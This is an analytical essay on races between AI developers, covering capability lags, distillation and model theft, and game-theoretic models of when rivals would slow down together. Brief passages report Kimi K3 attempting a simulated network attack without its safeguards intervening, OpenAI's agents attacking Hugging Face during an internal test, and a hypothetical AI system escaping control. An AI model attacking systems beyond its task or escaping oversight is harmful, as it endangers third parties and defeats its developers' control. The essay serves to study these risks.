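A model that lags on average can also succeed occasionally. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 gained full control of a target in none of 41 tasks, whereas the best American models did so in 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for those models. But it finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot later published the model's weights, according to TechInformed. If the true success rate is one in ten,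 an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

Faster progress makes a lag measured in months harder to interpret. If the whole field moves twice as fast and the lag stays at six months, followers are twice as far behind in capability. But defenders still have only six months to prepare for each new danger, and they must prepare for more of them at once.

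### Distillation and theft

Careful developers can also shorten the lag without meaning to. Distillation trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, and companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also says that when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

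Anthropic argues that models that other companies train on Claude's answers are unlikely to keep its safeguards. That is plausible, because a company copying Claude's coding skills has little reason to collect its refusals, and training on answers doesn't copy the monitoring that Anthropic runs around Claude. A careful developer's research can therefore make a careless developer's models more capable without making that developer more careful.

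How much distillation contributes is much less certain. OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry (2026), *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*), but Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation. When American officials made the claim about Kimi K3, researchers objected that evidence was lacking, and some credited the model's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the official accusations and Anthropic's figures do not measure how much Chinese AI as a whole owes to distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that distillation had entered mainstream industrial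 use in China, but that it can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

Leading developers can limit which capabilities spread through copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 may be weak at cyberattacks because Anthropic blocks advanced answers about them, leaving few to copy. This is speculation, though it fits the test results. But one company's precautions may also send copiers to another. Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90–99%, and anonymous sources claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*). If the sources are right, protection against distillation is close to a weakest-link good, because copiers go to whichever strong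 model has the loosest defences.

Theft of a model's parameters would be worse than distillation. The thief would get the whole model at once, perhaps before its release, and could remove its safeguards as users of open-weight models do. Suppose a careful developer's own work carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and there is a 5% chance that its model is stolen by someone who then has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The possibility of theft raises the total risk from that developer's work to about 3.5%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, notes that securing its models puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, while society gets the benefit. Even a developer that does careful safety work may therefore spend too little on security.

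### Can the leader defend everyone?

The best reply to the second premise is Amodei's hope that well-built AI will defend people against carelessly built AI. If a careful leader could protect everyone, defence would follow the best-shot rule, and a large enough lead could make up for another developer's carelessness. This is also an argument for speed, since a careful developer that falls behind can't provide that protection.

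To bring the total risk in the five-developer example back down from 35.4% to 9.6%, the leader's defences would have to prevent 14 out of every 15 catastrophes that the careless developer would otherwise cause. If the defences worked equally well against the mistakes of all five developers, preventing about three quarters of catastrophes would be enough.

In computer security, much of this depends on timing. A leader's model can find a flaw before a model without safeguards can exploit it, but the software's maker must then write a fix and users must install it. If the second model lags by six months, users are safe from that flaw if the fix is installed within four months, but exposed for two months if it takes eight. Publishing the fix can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before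 users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws first is little help between a fix's publication and its delivery to users, though software makers could shorten that interval.

Varian gives a more general condition. The attacker gives up if the ratio of the defender's cost to its potential loss is lower than the ratio of the attacker's cost to its potential gain. Otherwise the attacker keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything it can. Suppose a unit of effort costs each side $1, the defender could lose $100 and the attacker could gain $10. The ratios are 0.01 and 0.1, so the attacker gives up. If a careless developer's model makes attacks 20 times cheaper, the attacker's ratio falls to 0.005 and the attacker no longer gives up. To reverse this, the leader's tools would have to make defence more than twice as cheap. They would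 not need to match the twentyfold reduction, because the defender started with a tenfold advantage. A terrorist who values destruction for its own sake is much harder to deter than a thief.

Defenders don't always need the strongest model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* responds that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

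Paying for defence is another problem. Hirshleifer concluded that people undersupply best-shot goods more than other public goods, because each person can leave the work to somebody else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported laboratory experiments that strongly confirmed the prediction that free riding would be greatest with these goods. A leader that protected everyone would bear most of the cost, while rivals that contributed nothing would be just as safe.

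A lead of 4–10 months is also short for biological defence. A model may design a treatment quickly, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it. The lead is more useful if governments have already built general protections such as air filtration and disease monitoring, which work without anyone having to predict the particular weapon.

If another developer's AI system escaped, the leading developer would need a system strong enough to find and stop it, and permission to act inside other people's computers. It would also have to be sure that its own system was safe. If the two developers had trained their models in similar ways, that system might have the same flaw that let the other one escape.

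## Why a developer gains little by slowing down alone

If the best-placed developer can't reliably defend everyone against a careless rival, it could slow down instead, but according to the third premise it would lose ground and remove little of the total risk. Several formal models support the claim that it would lose ground. They give weaker support to the claim that it would remove little risk, because one developer's restraint achieves more when it has few rivals and they can see what it is doing.

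### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect the risk, so a careful team that finishes second does not make a disaster less likely.

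Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team gets 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs.

Suppose first that no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

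s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s. The table applies their formulas to the case where μ is 1, so that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest ability to the highest.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's ability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
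| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is usually more likely with more teams or more enmity. It is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's ability. When they know every team's ability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is dangerous. But when enmity is low, knowing every team's ability can be safer than each team knowing only its own, as in the first row. And if ability matters far more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, extra teams can make a disaster less likely, because only weak teams take risks and they rarely win against many competitors.

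Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that takes every precaution alone, but their rules show what would happen. Take two teams with full enmity, neither of which knows its own or the other's ability. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one team secretly switches to complete safety, its rival stays at 0.5 and wins seven times out of eight, so the risk falls only to 44%. If the rival learns of the switch before it chooses, it raises its safety to about 0.82, because it will probably win anyway, and the risk falls to 12%. The cautious team then wins a third of the time instead of half, but it is better off because all of its wins are safe, whereas half of its earlier wins would have been disasters.

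That encouraging result depends on having a single rival. With five teams, a completely cautious one almost never wins, and the other four race one another much as they would without it, so the risk falls only from 80% to 75%.

### The price of a month's delay

Armstrong's teams choose how many precautions to take. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, fixes the safety effort and lets developers choose their speed. The scenario is the one in Gan's earlier paper. At any moment the hazard is

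λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 at the start of the scenario to 1 at the end. h(F) is the monthly state risk of having a model that capable. k(F) is the step risk for each unit of new capability, so multiplying it by the speed of progress gives the step risk per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both risks. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts every later hazard by about 64%.

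Delay adds safety knowledge but lengthens exposure. V is the net amount by which one more month's delay lowers the total hazard, H.

Three developers start from the same position. Each spends 5% of its computing power on safety research, chooses how much to spend on capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. They compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival to the prize by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any of the three destroys the prize and all three businesses.

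Now suppose one of N developers can arrive a month sooner. Its own models carry 1/N of the hazard, so hurrying adds V/N to H and lowers its expected payoff by about that fraction. In return it gains r, the monthly discount rate, because it receives its payoff earlier. It also gains κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning. Here π is the prize's share of the industry's value, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and (N − 1)/N is the chance that somebody else would have won. The developer stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

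V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the hurdle, which is how much hazard a month of delay must remove before the developer will accept it:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 8.3% a month, so the extra month must lower H by 0.083. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the hurdle. Another 0.50 points come from hazard that falls on the other two developers, which each developer ignores. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

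A common rule slows all three developers together, so nobody's odds of winning change. Whoever sets the rule also counts the whole hazard, so the hurdle depends only on the discount rate. It falls to 0.25%, about one thirty-third of its previous level.

Racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research, finish the scenario in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and run a 6% risk. This rule maximises the developers' joint profits and ignores their customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm, so even a selfish industry would go far more slowly if it could act as one. A rule that delayed arrival by at most a year would reduce research only to 7.7% of computing power and the risk only to 47%.

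### What one developer's restraint achieves

Gan also calculates what happens when one of the three developers slows down and the other two respond in their own interest. The table's figures for the restrained developer's chance of winning the prize come from putting the research shares back into Gan's formulas. If nobody slows down, that chance is 33% and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Its chance of the prize | Risk if it slows alone | Risk if all three adopt its share |
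|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 1% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 14% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 19% | 68% | 52% |

The developer certainly falls behind. In the first row, it nearly abandons capability research and gives up almost any chance of the prize, but achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. Most of that reduction comes from its own models, which would no longer add much hazard. Even if the rivals had not slowed at all, the risk would have fallen to about 61%.

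But a fall from 75% to 57% is a large reduction in the chance of a catastrophe, which "removes little of the total risk" understates. The developer also loses less than its reduced chance of the prize suggests, because it keeps the rest of its business and is more likely to survive to enjoy it. On Gan's figures, its expected payoff falls by about a fifth in the first row and by only a few per cent in the other two. A real company might see this differently, because it has to pay for chips and satisfy investors long before the race ends, and Gan leaves revenue earned along the way out of the payoff. If it thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, it will also see little benefit in a better chance of survival.

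The result also depends on the three developers being equally dangerous. In the earlier example with four careful developers at 2% and a careless one at 30%, the total risk was 35.4%. If one of the careful developers shut down completely, the total would fall only to 34.1%, compared with 7.8% if the careless one did. The developers most willing to slow down are probably the careful ones, and the third premise holds for them in a group like this.

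In this model, a promise by all three developers to adopt the slower pace would not hold unless something enforced it. At that pace, a month's delay removes far less hazard than the 8.3% each developer requires in return, so each would gain by speeding up again.

More safety work can't replace a limit on speed, at least with these numbers. If all three developers had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share spent on research from 50% to 75% in response, and the risk would fall only to 54%. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. Likewise, if safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% if the developers kept the same speed, but they would speed up, and it would fall only to 66%.

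### How much of this is assumed

The 75% is an input to Gan's model. Like the 18 months, it is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Most of the other parameters are also assumptions, including the size of the prize and the split between state risk and step risk. Gan assumes that developers put half their computing power into research, then calculates how much a head start must be worth to explain that share. If a head start counted for half as much, the three developers would put 8% of their computing power into research and run a 49% risk. If it counted for twice as much, they would put everything left after safety work into research and run an 81% risk.

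Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% risk at full speed. The hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, but that is still almost seven times the hurdle under a common rule, which would reduce the risk to about 4%. The calculation no longer works if the risk at full speed is below roughly 12%. Each developer would then see so little danger that it would go past 50% research even with no prize to win, because of discounting and the hazard it ignores. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5–10%, so readers who share that view can't rely on these numbers, though the formula for the hurdle still applies.

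The share of the danger that we attribute to the contest depends on which cause we remove first. If we first remove the contest, so that speed no longer affects who wins, research falls to 0.33% and the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If we first make each developer count all the hazard from its own research, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because a developer that counts only a third of its hazard gives three times as much weight to any reward for speed, so each cause makes the other worse. Either remedy would help a great deal by itself.

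Liability is one way to make developers count the harm they would do to others. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues that the race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin, and calculates how much private liability that would take. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. The law would therefore have to make developers pay for the risk beforehand, for instance through compulsory insurance.

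### Sharing discoveries and limiting the field

In Gan's model, open source would slow developers down to the pace of the common rule. Every developer would publish its capability findings at once, so all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would remove the contest. Each developer's research would also make every developer's models more capable and more dangerous, so no developer could treat part of the hazard as somebody else's, and the hurdle would fall to r.

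This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The teams in their model learn who is ahead but can't catch up, while the developers in Gan's share the discoveries themselves.

Real open source would fall well short of this. A developer that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps its best work private can still race. Gan points out that published findings also reach foreign rivals. More seriously, Gan's model treats catastrophe as a loss of control and leaves out criminals. Someone planning a biological attack would benefit from open publication even if it made every developer slow down. The result is therefore better understood as an explanation of why developers race than as advice to publish everything.

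Having fewer competitors would also weaken the race. In Gan's main calculation, two developers choose 11% research and run a 53% risk, while four or five go as fast as they can and run an 81% risk. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each new developer instead adds its own hazard, each may race less hard as the field grows, but the total risk still rises from one developer to five in every case Gan tried.

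*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different argument. In the paper's model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely once AGI arrives. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

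Dziuda argues, in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that firms keep racing in that situation because each would suffer the catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning could explain why some company leaders spend billions on AI while warning about it and asking for regulation. A rule that also bound their rivals would remove the pressure to keep racing.

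More resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the number of firms. They make AGI more dangerous when many firms compete, but can make it safer when there are few, because each firm can then invest in both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with only two or three serious competitors.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can sometimes gain by convincingly committing to a slower and safer course, because its competitors then slow down too. This agrees with the two-team calculation above and, more weakly, with Gan's model, in which rivals cut their research from 50% to 35%. But rivals don't always slow down. In Gan's model with three developers, they would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up if the prize were worth less than three times the business each developer keeps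 anyway. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times that value, so rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown.

### People in a simulated race

These models assume that developers calculate their own advantage correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 participants online and based their main analysis on 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

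Each player earned 1 unit in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had gone further at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

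Under these rules, a player who is cautious alone does badly. Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, but a player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect only 5.4. If both always chose Unsafe, each could expect 61 units when the maximum risk was 10%, 27 when it was 60% and 6.8 when it was 90%. So even at the highest risk, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe did slightly better by doing the same than by always choosing Safe.

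Fernández Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model to see which strategies would spread under these rules. Players in the model tend to copy others who earn more, and occasionally try something else, rather than work out the best move. With a maximum risk of 10%, always choosing Unsafe took over. At 60%, the most successful players started with Unsafe and then copied their rival's previous move. At 90%, they did the same but started with Safe.

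Always choosing Safe was never stable, because a rival could choose Unsafe once, play Safe from then on and win by half a step at almost no risk. Caution that responded to the rival succeeded at 90%, partly because a player who stayed half a step behind an Unsafe rival never faced the setback. A real developer couldn't protect itself by losing on purpose, since a rival's catastrophe would harm it too.

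Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the 90% group would be more careful than the 60% group and that a person's attitude to risk would affect the choice, but neither prediction held. They added the 10% group later and then looked for other patterns, so the findings about rivals and position are exploratory.

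The opponent's last move had the clearest effect. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen it. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either option, that means a 70% chance of choosing Unsafe. In more detailed versions, the odds were 1.8 or 1.9 times as high. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allows for each pair's general tendency, they were about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

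The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a developer takes more risks when it falls behind, though that may well be true.

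The participants also had far less at stake than a company's board, and much less time to think. They were playing for a bonus of at most £5 in a race that took minutes, with no staff, customers or regulators to object. The setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment can't test whether one developer's caution removes much of a danger that everyone shares. The payoffs also made Unsafe the better choice in every round, which may exaggerate the real advantage of cutting corners.

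People's habit of responding in kind, which researchers have also seen in many other repeated games, might carry over to AI companies. It applies to caution as well as risk, since participants were less likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had chosen Safe. But participants always saw their opponent's choice at the end of the round, whereas a company that slows down may have trouble proving it to its rivals.

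## When rival developers would slow down together

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei, who head two leading developers, said they would like AI to advance more slowly. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world would join it. He answered "I think so", according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). In a separate conversation with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good but would require coordination. Amodei expected AI to overtake people in one or two years and wished the world had the five to ten years that Hassabis expected.

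The moderator remarked that Amodei could just slow down. Amodei replied that foreign adversaries were building the same technology and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out (World Economic Forum transcript).

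Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, each would break a promise to slow down whenever he could get away with it. But their remarks also fit another situation, in which each would gladly slow down if he were sure the other would too.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down. In an assurance game, a developer prefers to slow down if its rival does, and races only because it fears the rival won't.

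The kind of game that AI developers are playing can depend on how dangerous racing is. In an invented example, two developers, A and B, earn 4 each if they both slow down, or if they both race and nothing goes wrong. A developer that races alone earns 6 and leaves its rival with 1. But if either races, there is a chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

If that chance is 20%, the expected payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

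| 20% chance of catastrophe | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0.8, 4.8 |
| A races | 4.8, 0.8 | 3.2, 3.2 |

If the chance is 50%, the same developers are in an assurance game.

| 50% chance of catastrophe | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 4, 4 | 0.5, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

A developer that is sure its rival will slow down now prefers to slow down too, because slowing down is worth 4 to it and racing is worth 3. But if the rival races, the danger exists anyway, and racing is still better than falling behind. Each developer will therefore slow down only if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do so. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game when the chance of catastrophe passes one third.

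A rule that binds both developers would help in either game, but in the assurance game a believable promise is enough, since neither developer gains by breaking it.

The Davos remarks don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also welcome a pause that everyone joined, because it would earn 4 instead of 3.2. A more revealing question for Hassabis would be whether he would stay paused if he knew his rivals had stopped and couldn't restart. Amodei's wish for an enforceable agreement suggests he sees a prisoner's dilemma with foreign rivals, while his confidence about Hassabis suggests an assurance game between the two of them.

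### Seeing a rival stop

In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled a race in which the danger grows as technology advances. Two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped cannot restart. Each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it disappears once both firms have stopped. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

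If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how far either will go. Suppose one firm has stopped. The other gains by continuing as long as a little more technology raises its profits by a larger proportion than the added chance of catastrophe. The limit is the first level of technology, t, at which

∂ log π / ∂t₁ ≤ λ(t)

where π is a firm's profit, t₁ is its own technology, both firms are at level t, and λ is the hazard. A firm that stops at this point knows that its rival will see it and stop too, because the rival no longer gains by going on alone. Neither firm therefore goes further. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each stop leaves one fewer in the race until the last one prefers to stop as well.

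The limit can still be far too high for everyone else. In one example, taking a unit of time as a year, a firm level with its rival gains 30% a year from better technology and another 50% from taking market share. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows at a rate of 40% a year. The firms may continue until it reaches 0.8, after about three and a half years, when the chance of a catastrophe having occurred is 78%. In every equilibrium they continue for at least 1.9 years, and the chance is at least 44%. Competition therefore adds risk even with perfect observation. If a technological lead won no market share, the firms would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of catastrophe.

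The limit also depends on the danger ending when development stops. If the danger lasts as long as the technology exists, as state risk does, a firm will instead stop only if its gain from continuing is at most λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard rises and r is the discount rate. Its decision then depends on how fast the hazard is growing. In the example above, this expression never exceeds 0.4, while the gain stays at 0.8, so the limit disappears and the firms would keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh explain that firms already living with a severe risk have little left to lose by adding to it.

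### Slow detection and doubts about the rival

A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, while the rival continues to endanger both. If detection is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and a catastrophe is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. Faster detection rules out endless racing, but each firm would still prefer the other to stop first. While they wait, they may overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the detection delay.

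In the paper's main numerical example, the hazard rate is 1 per year, which means a 63% chance of catastrophe within a year. The firms could race forever only if a stop took more than 15 years to detect on average. Slow detection is therefore a weak obstacle to stopping in this example, as long as the firms trust each other completely.

Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival may be irrational and never stop, and they measure trust as the probability each firm gives to the other being rational. With an average detection delay of two years, their formulas give three ranges of trust. Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to catastrophe. Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may both stop at once or both race forever, and either course is stable. Above 17%, a firm can benefit from stopping first, which makes endless racing less likely. At 50%, two firms that are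 in fact rational race forever with a probability of at most about 4%.

These thresholds are low because an endless race in the example is worth only 1.2 years of current profit to each firm, while an immediate joint stop is worth ten. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, the firms would race in every equilibrium unless trust reached about 38%. With a constant hazard below 0.5, at least one firm would never stop, however much they trusted each other.

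Faster detection can at first make an early stop harder. Suppose the firms have agreed to stop today, but each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. The table uses the paper's formulas to value each firm's choices in years of current profit.

| Average delay in detecting a stop | Stop today as agreed | Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first, with no agreed date | Race forever |
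|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

When news that a rival has stopped takes four years to arrive, a firm that waits for confirmation keeps creating danger long after a rational rival has stopped, so it does better to stop as agreed. When the news takes a year, waiting adds little danger and protects the firm from stopping alone. But if both firms wait, neither stops, and the agreement collapses. When the news takes six months, a rational rival will follow so quickly that stopping first is slightly better than racing forever. One firm can then stop first and the other can follow.

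This differs from the danger that Armstrong and colleagues found in information, which came from knowing who was ahead.

### Keeping pace with safety research

Real developers can slow down without stopping, and they can speed up again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, as alignment research and institutions improve. Danger begins when the more advanced firm passes the threshold and lasts until the threshold catches up.

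If both firms start on the threshold and advance at speed g, they run no risk. This is joint pacing. A firm's profit is exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. When both firms pace, profits grow at g(α − β) a year. When both race, profits grow at α − β, but any year might bring a catastrophe. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold and a discount rate r, the two courses are worth

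pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Both firms are at least as well off pacing as racing if the hazard λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β). If α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5, this threshold is 0.1 a year. If r is 0.3 and the hazard is 0.2 a year, pacing is worth 5 years of current profit and racing is worth 3.33.

That comparison shows which course the firms would choose together, but each firm must also have a reason to keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

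- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.1 here, racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, or 0.25, both are equilibria.
- Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

When the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, they use the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

The lower cutoff matches the payoff comparison because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the value of joint racing, so it won't accept a pace worth less to it. The upper cutoff is higher because slowing alone costs more than slowing together. A firm that gives up some capability loses profit at rate α, but if its rival gives up as much, it regains some of that profit at rate β. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This is close to Irving's view that the danger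 already makes it rational to stop alone.

The middle region depends on firms being able to watch each other and respond. The next table shows their payoffs if each had to choose a speed once and keep to it.

| Hazard per year | Both pace | Race while the rival paces | Both race | Pace while the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 1.82 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.54 |

If the firms chose only once, a hazard of 0.2 would give them a prisoner's dilemma, because each would earn most by racing while its rival paced. But a rival that can see this will start racing too, ending that advantage. If each firm paces only as long as the other does, pacing can last without government enforcement. The firms' ability to observe and react to each other may matter as much as the payoffs. At a hazard of 0.3, even a single choice would be an assurance game, in which each firm does best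 by pacing if its rival does.

Pacing requires more restraint from the leader than from the follower. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader may have to wait. In one of their examples, a leader that slows until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival will never slow, loses only about 1.5% of its expected profit. But the hazard in that example is close to the upper cutoff, where a firm is nearly willing to slow down alone.

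The firms may also be too far above the safety threshold for a joint pause to be worthwhile to them. At a hazard of 0.2, both would wait for safety to catch up only if that took less than about 1.6 years. If it took longer, they would earn more by continuing to race, despite the danger.

### Models that rivals can't see

Fudenberg and Koh add unreleased models to the game by assuming that new capabilities become visible, earn money and create danger only after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret while its rival paces. With g at 0.5, a year of secret racing gives the firm a lead equal to half a year of progress at full speed. The rival can respond once the models appear, but it can't undo the lead.

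With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.2, joint pacing can survive a delay of up to 4.6 years. At a hazard of 0.12, the firms gain much less from avoiding the danger, and joint pacing can survive a delay of only about eight months. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, joint pacing survives any delay. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

The delay is a practical problem for the companies. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from unreleased models, so a rival that looked only at Anthropic's products would have underestimated it. The model also understates the danger of secrecy, because it assumes that hidden systems are harmless until deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a secret lead can expose a rival to danger before the rival can respond.

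Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal research, such as METR, could shorten the delay. In their earlier paper, however, faster news can also encourage firms to wait for each other. That risk is probably smaller when a slowdown is reversible, because a firm that goes first can speed up again if nobody follows.

### More rivals and uncertain safety progress

The two papers focus on two firms, while Hassabis was asked about every big AI company in the world. Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. In the assurance game described earlier, a developer had to be 60% confident that its rival wouldn't race. If it needed the same confidence that none of four independent rivals would race, it would have to be 88% sure of each.

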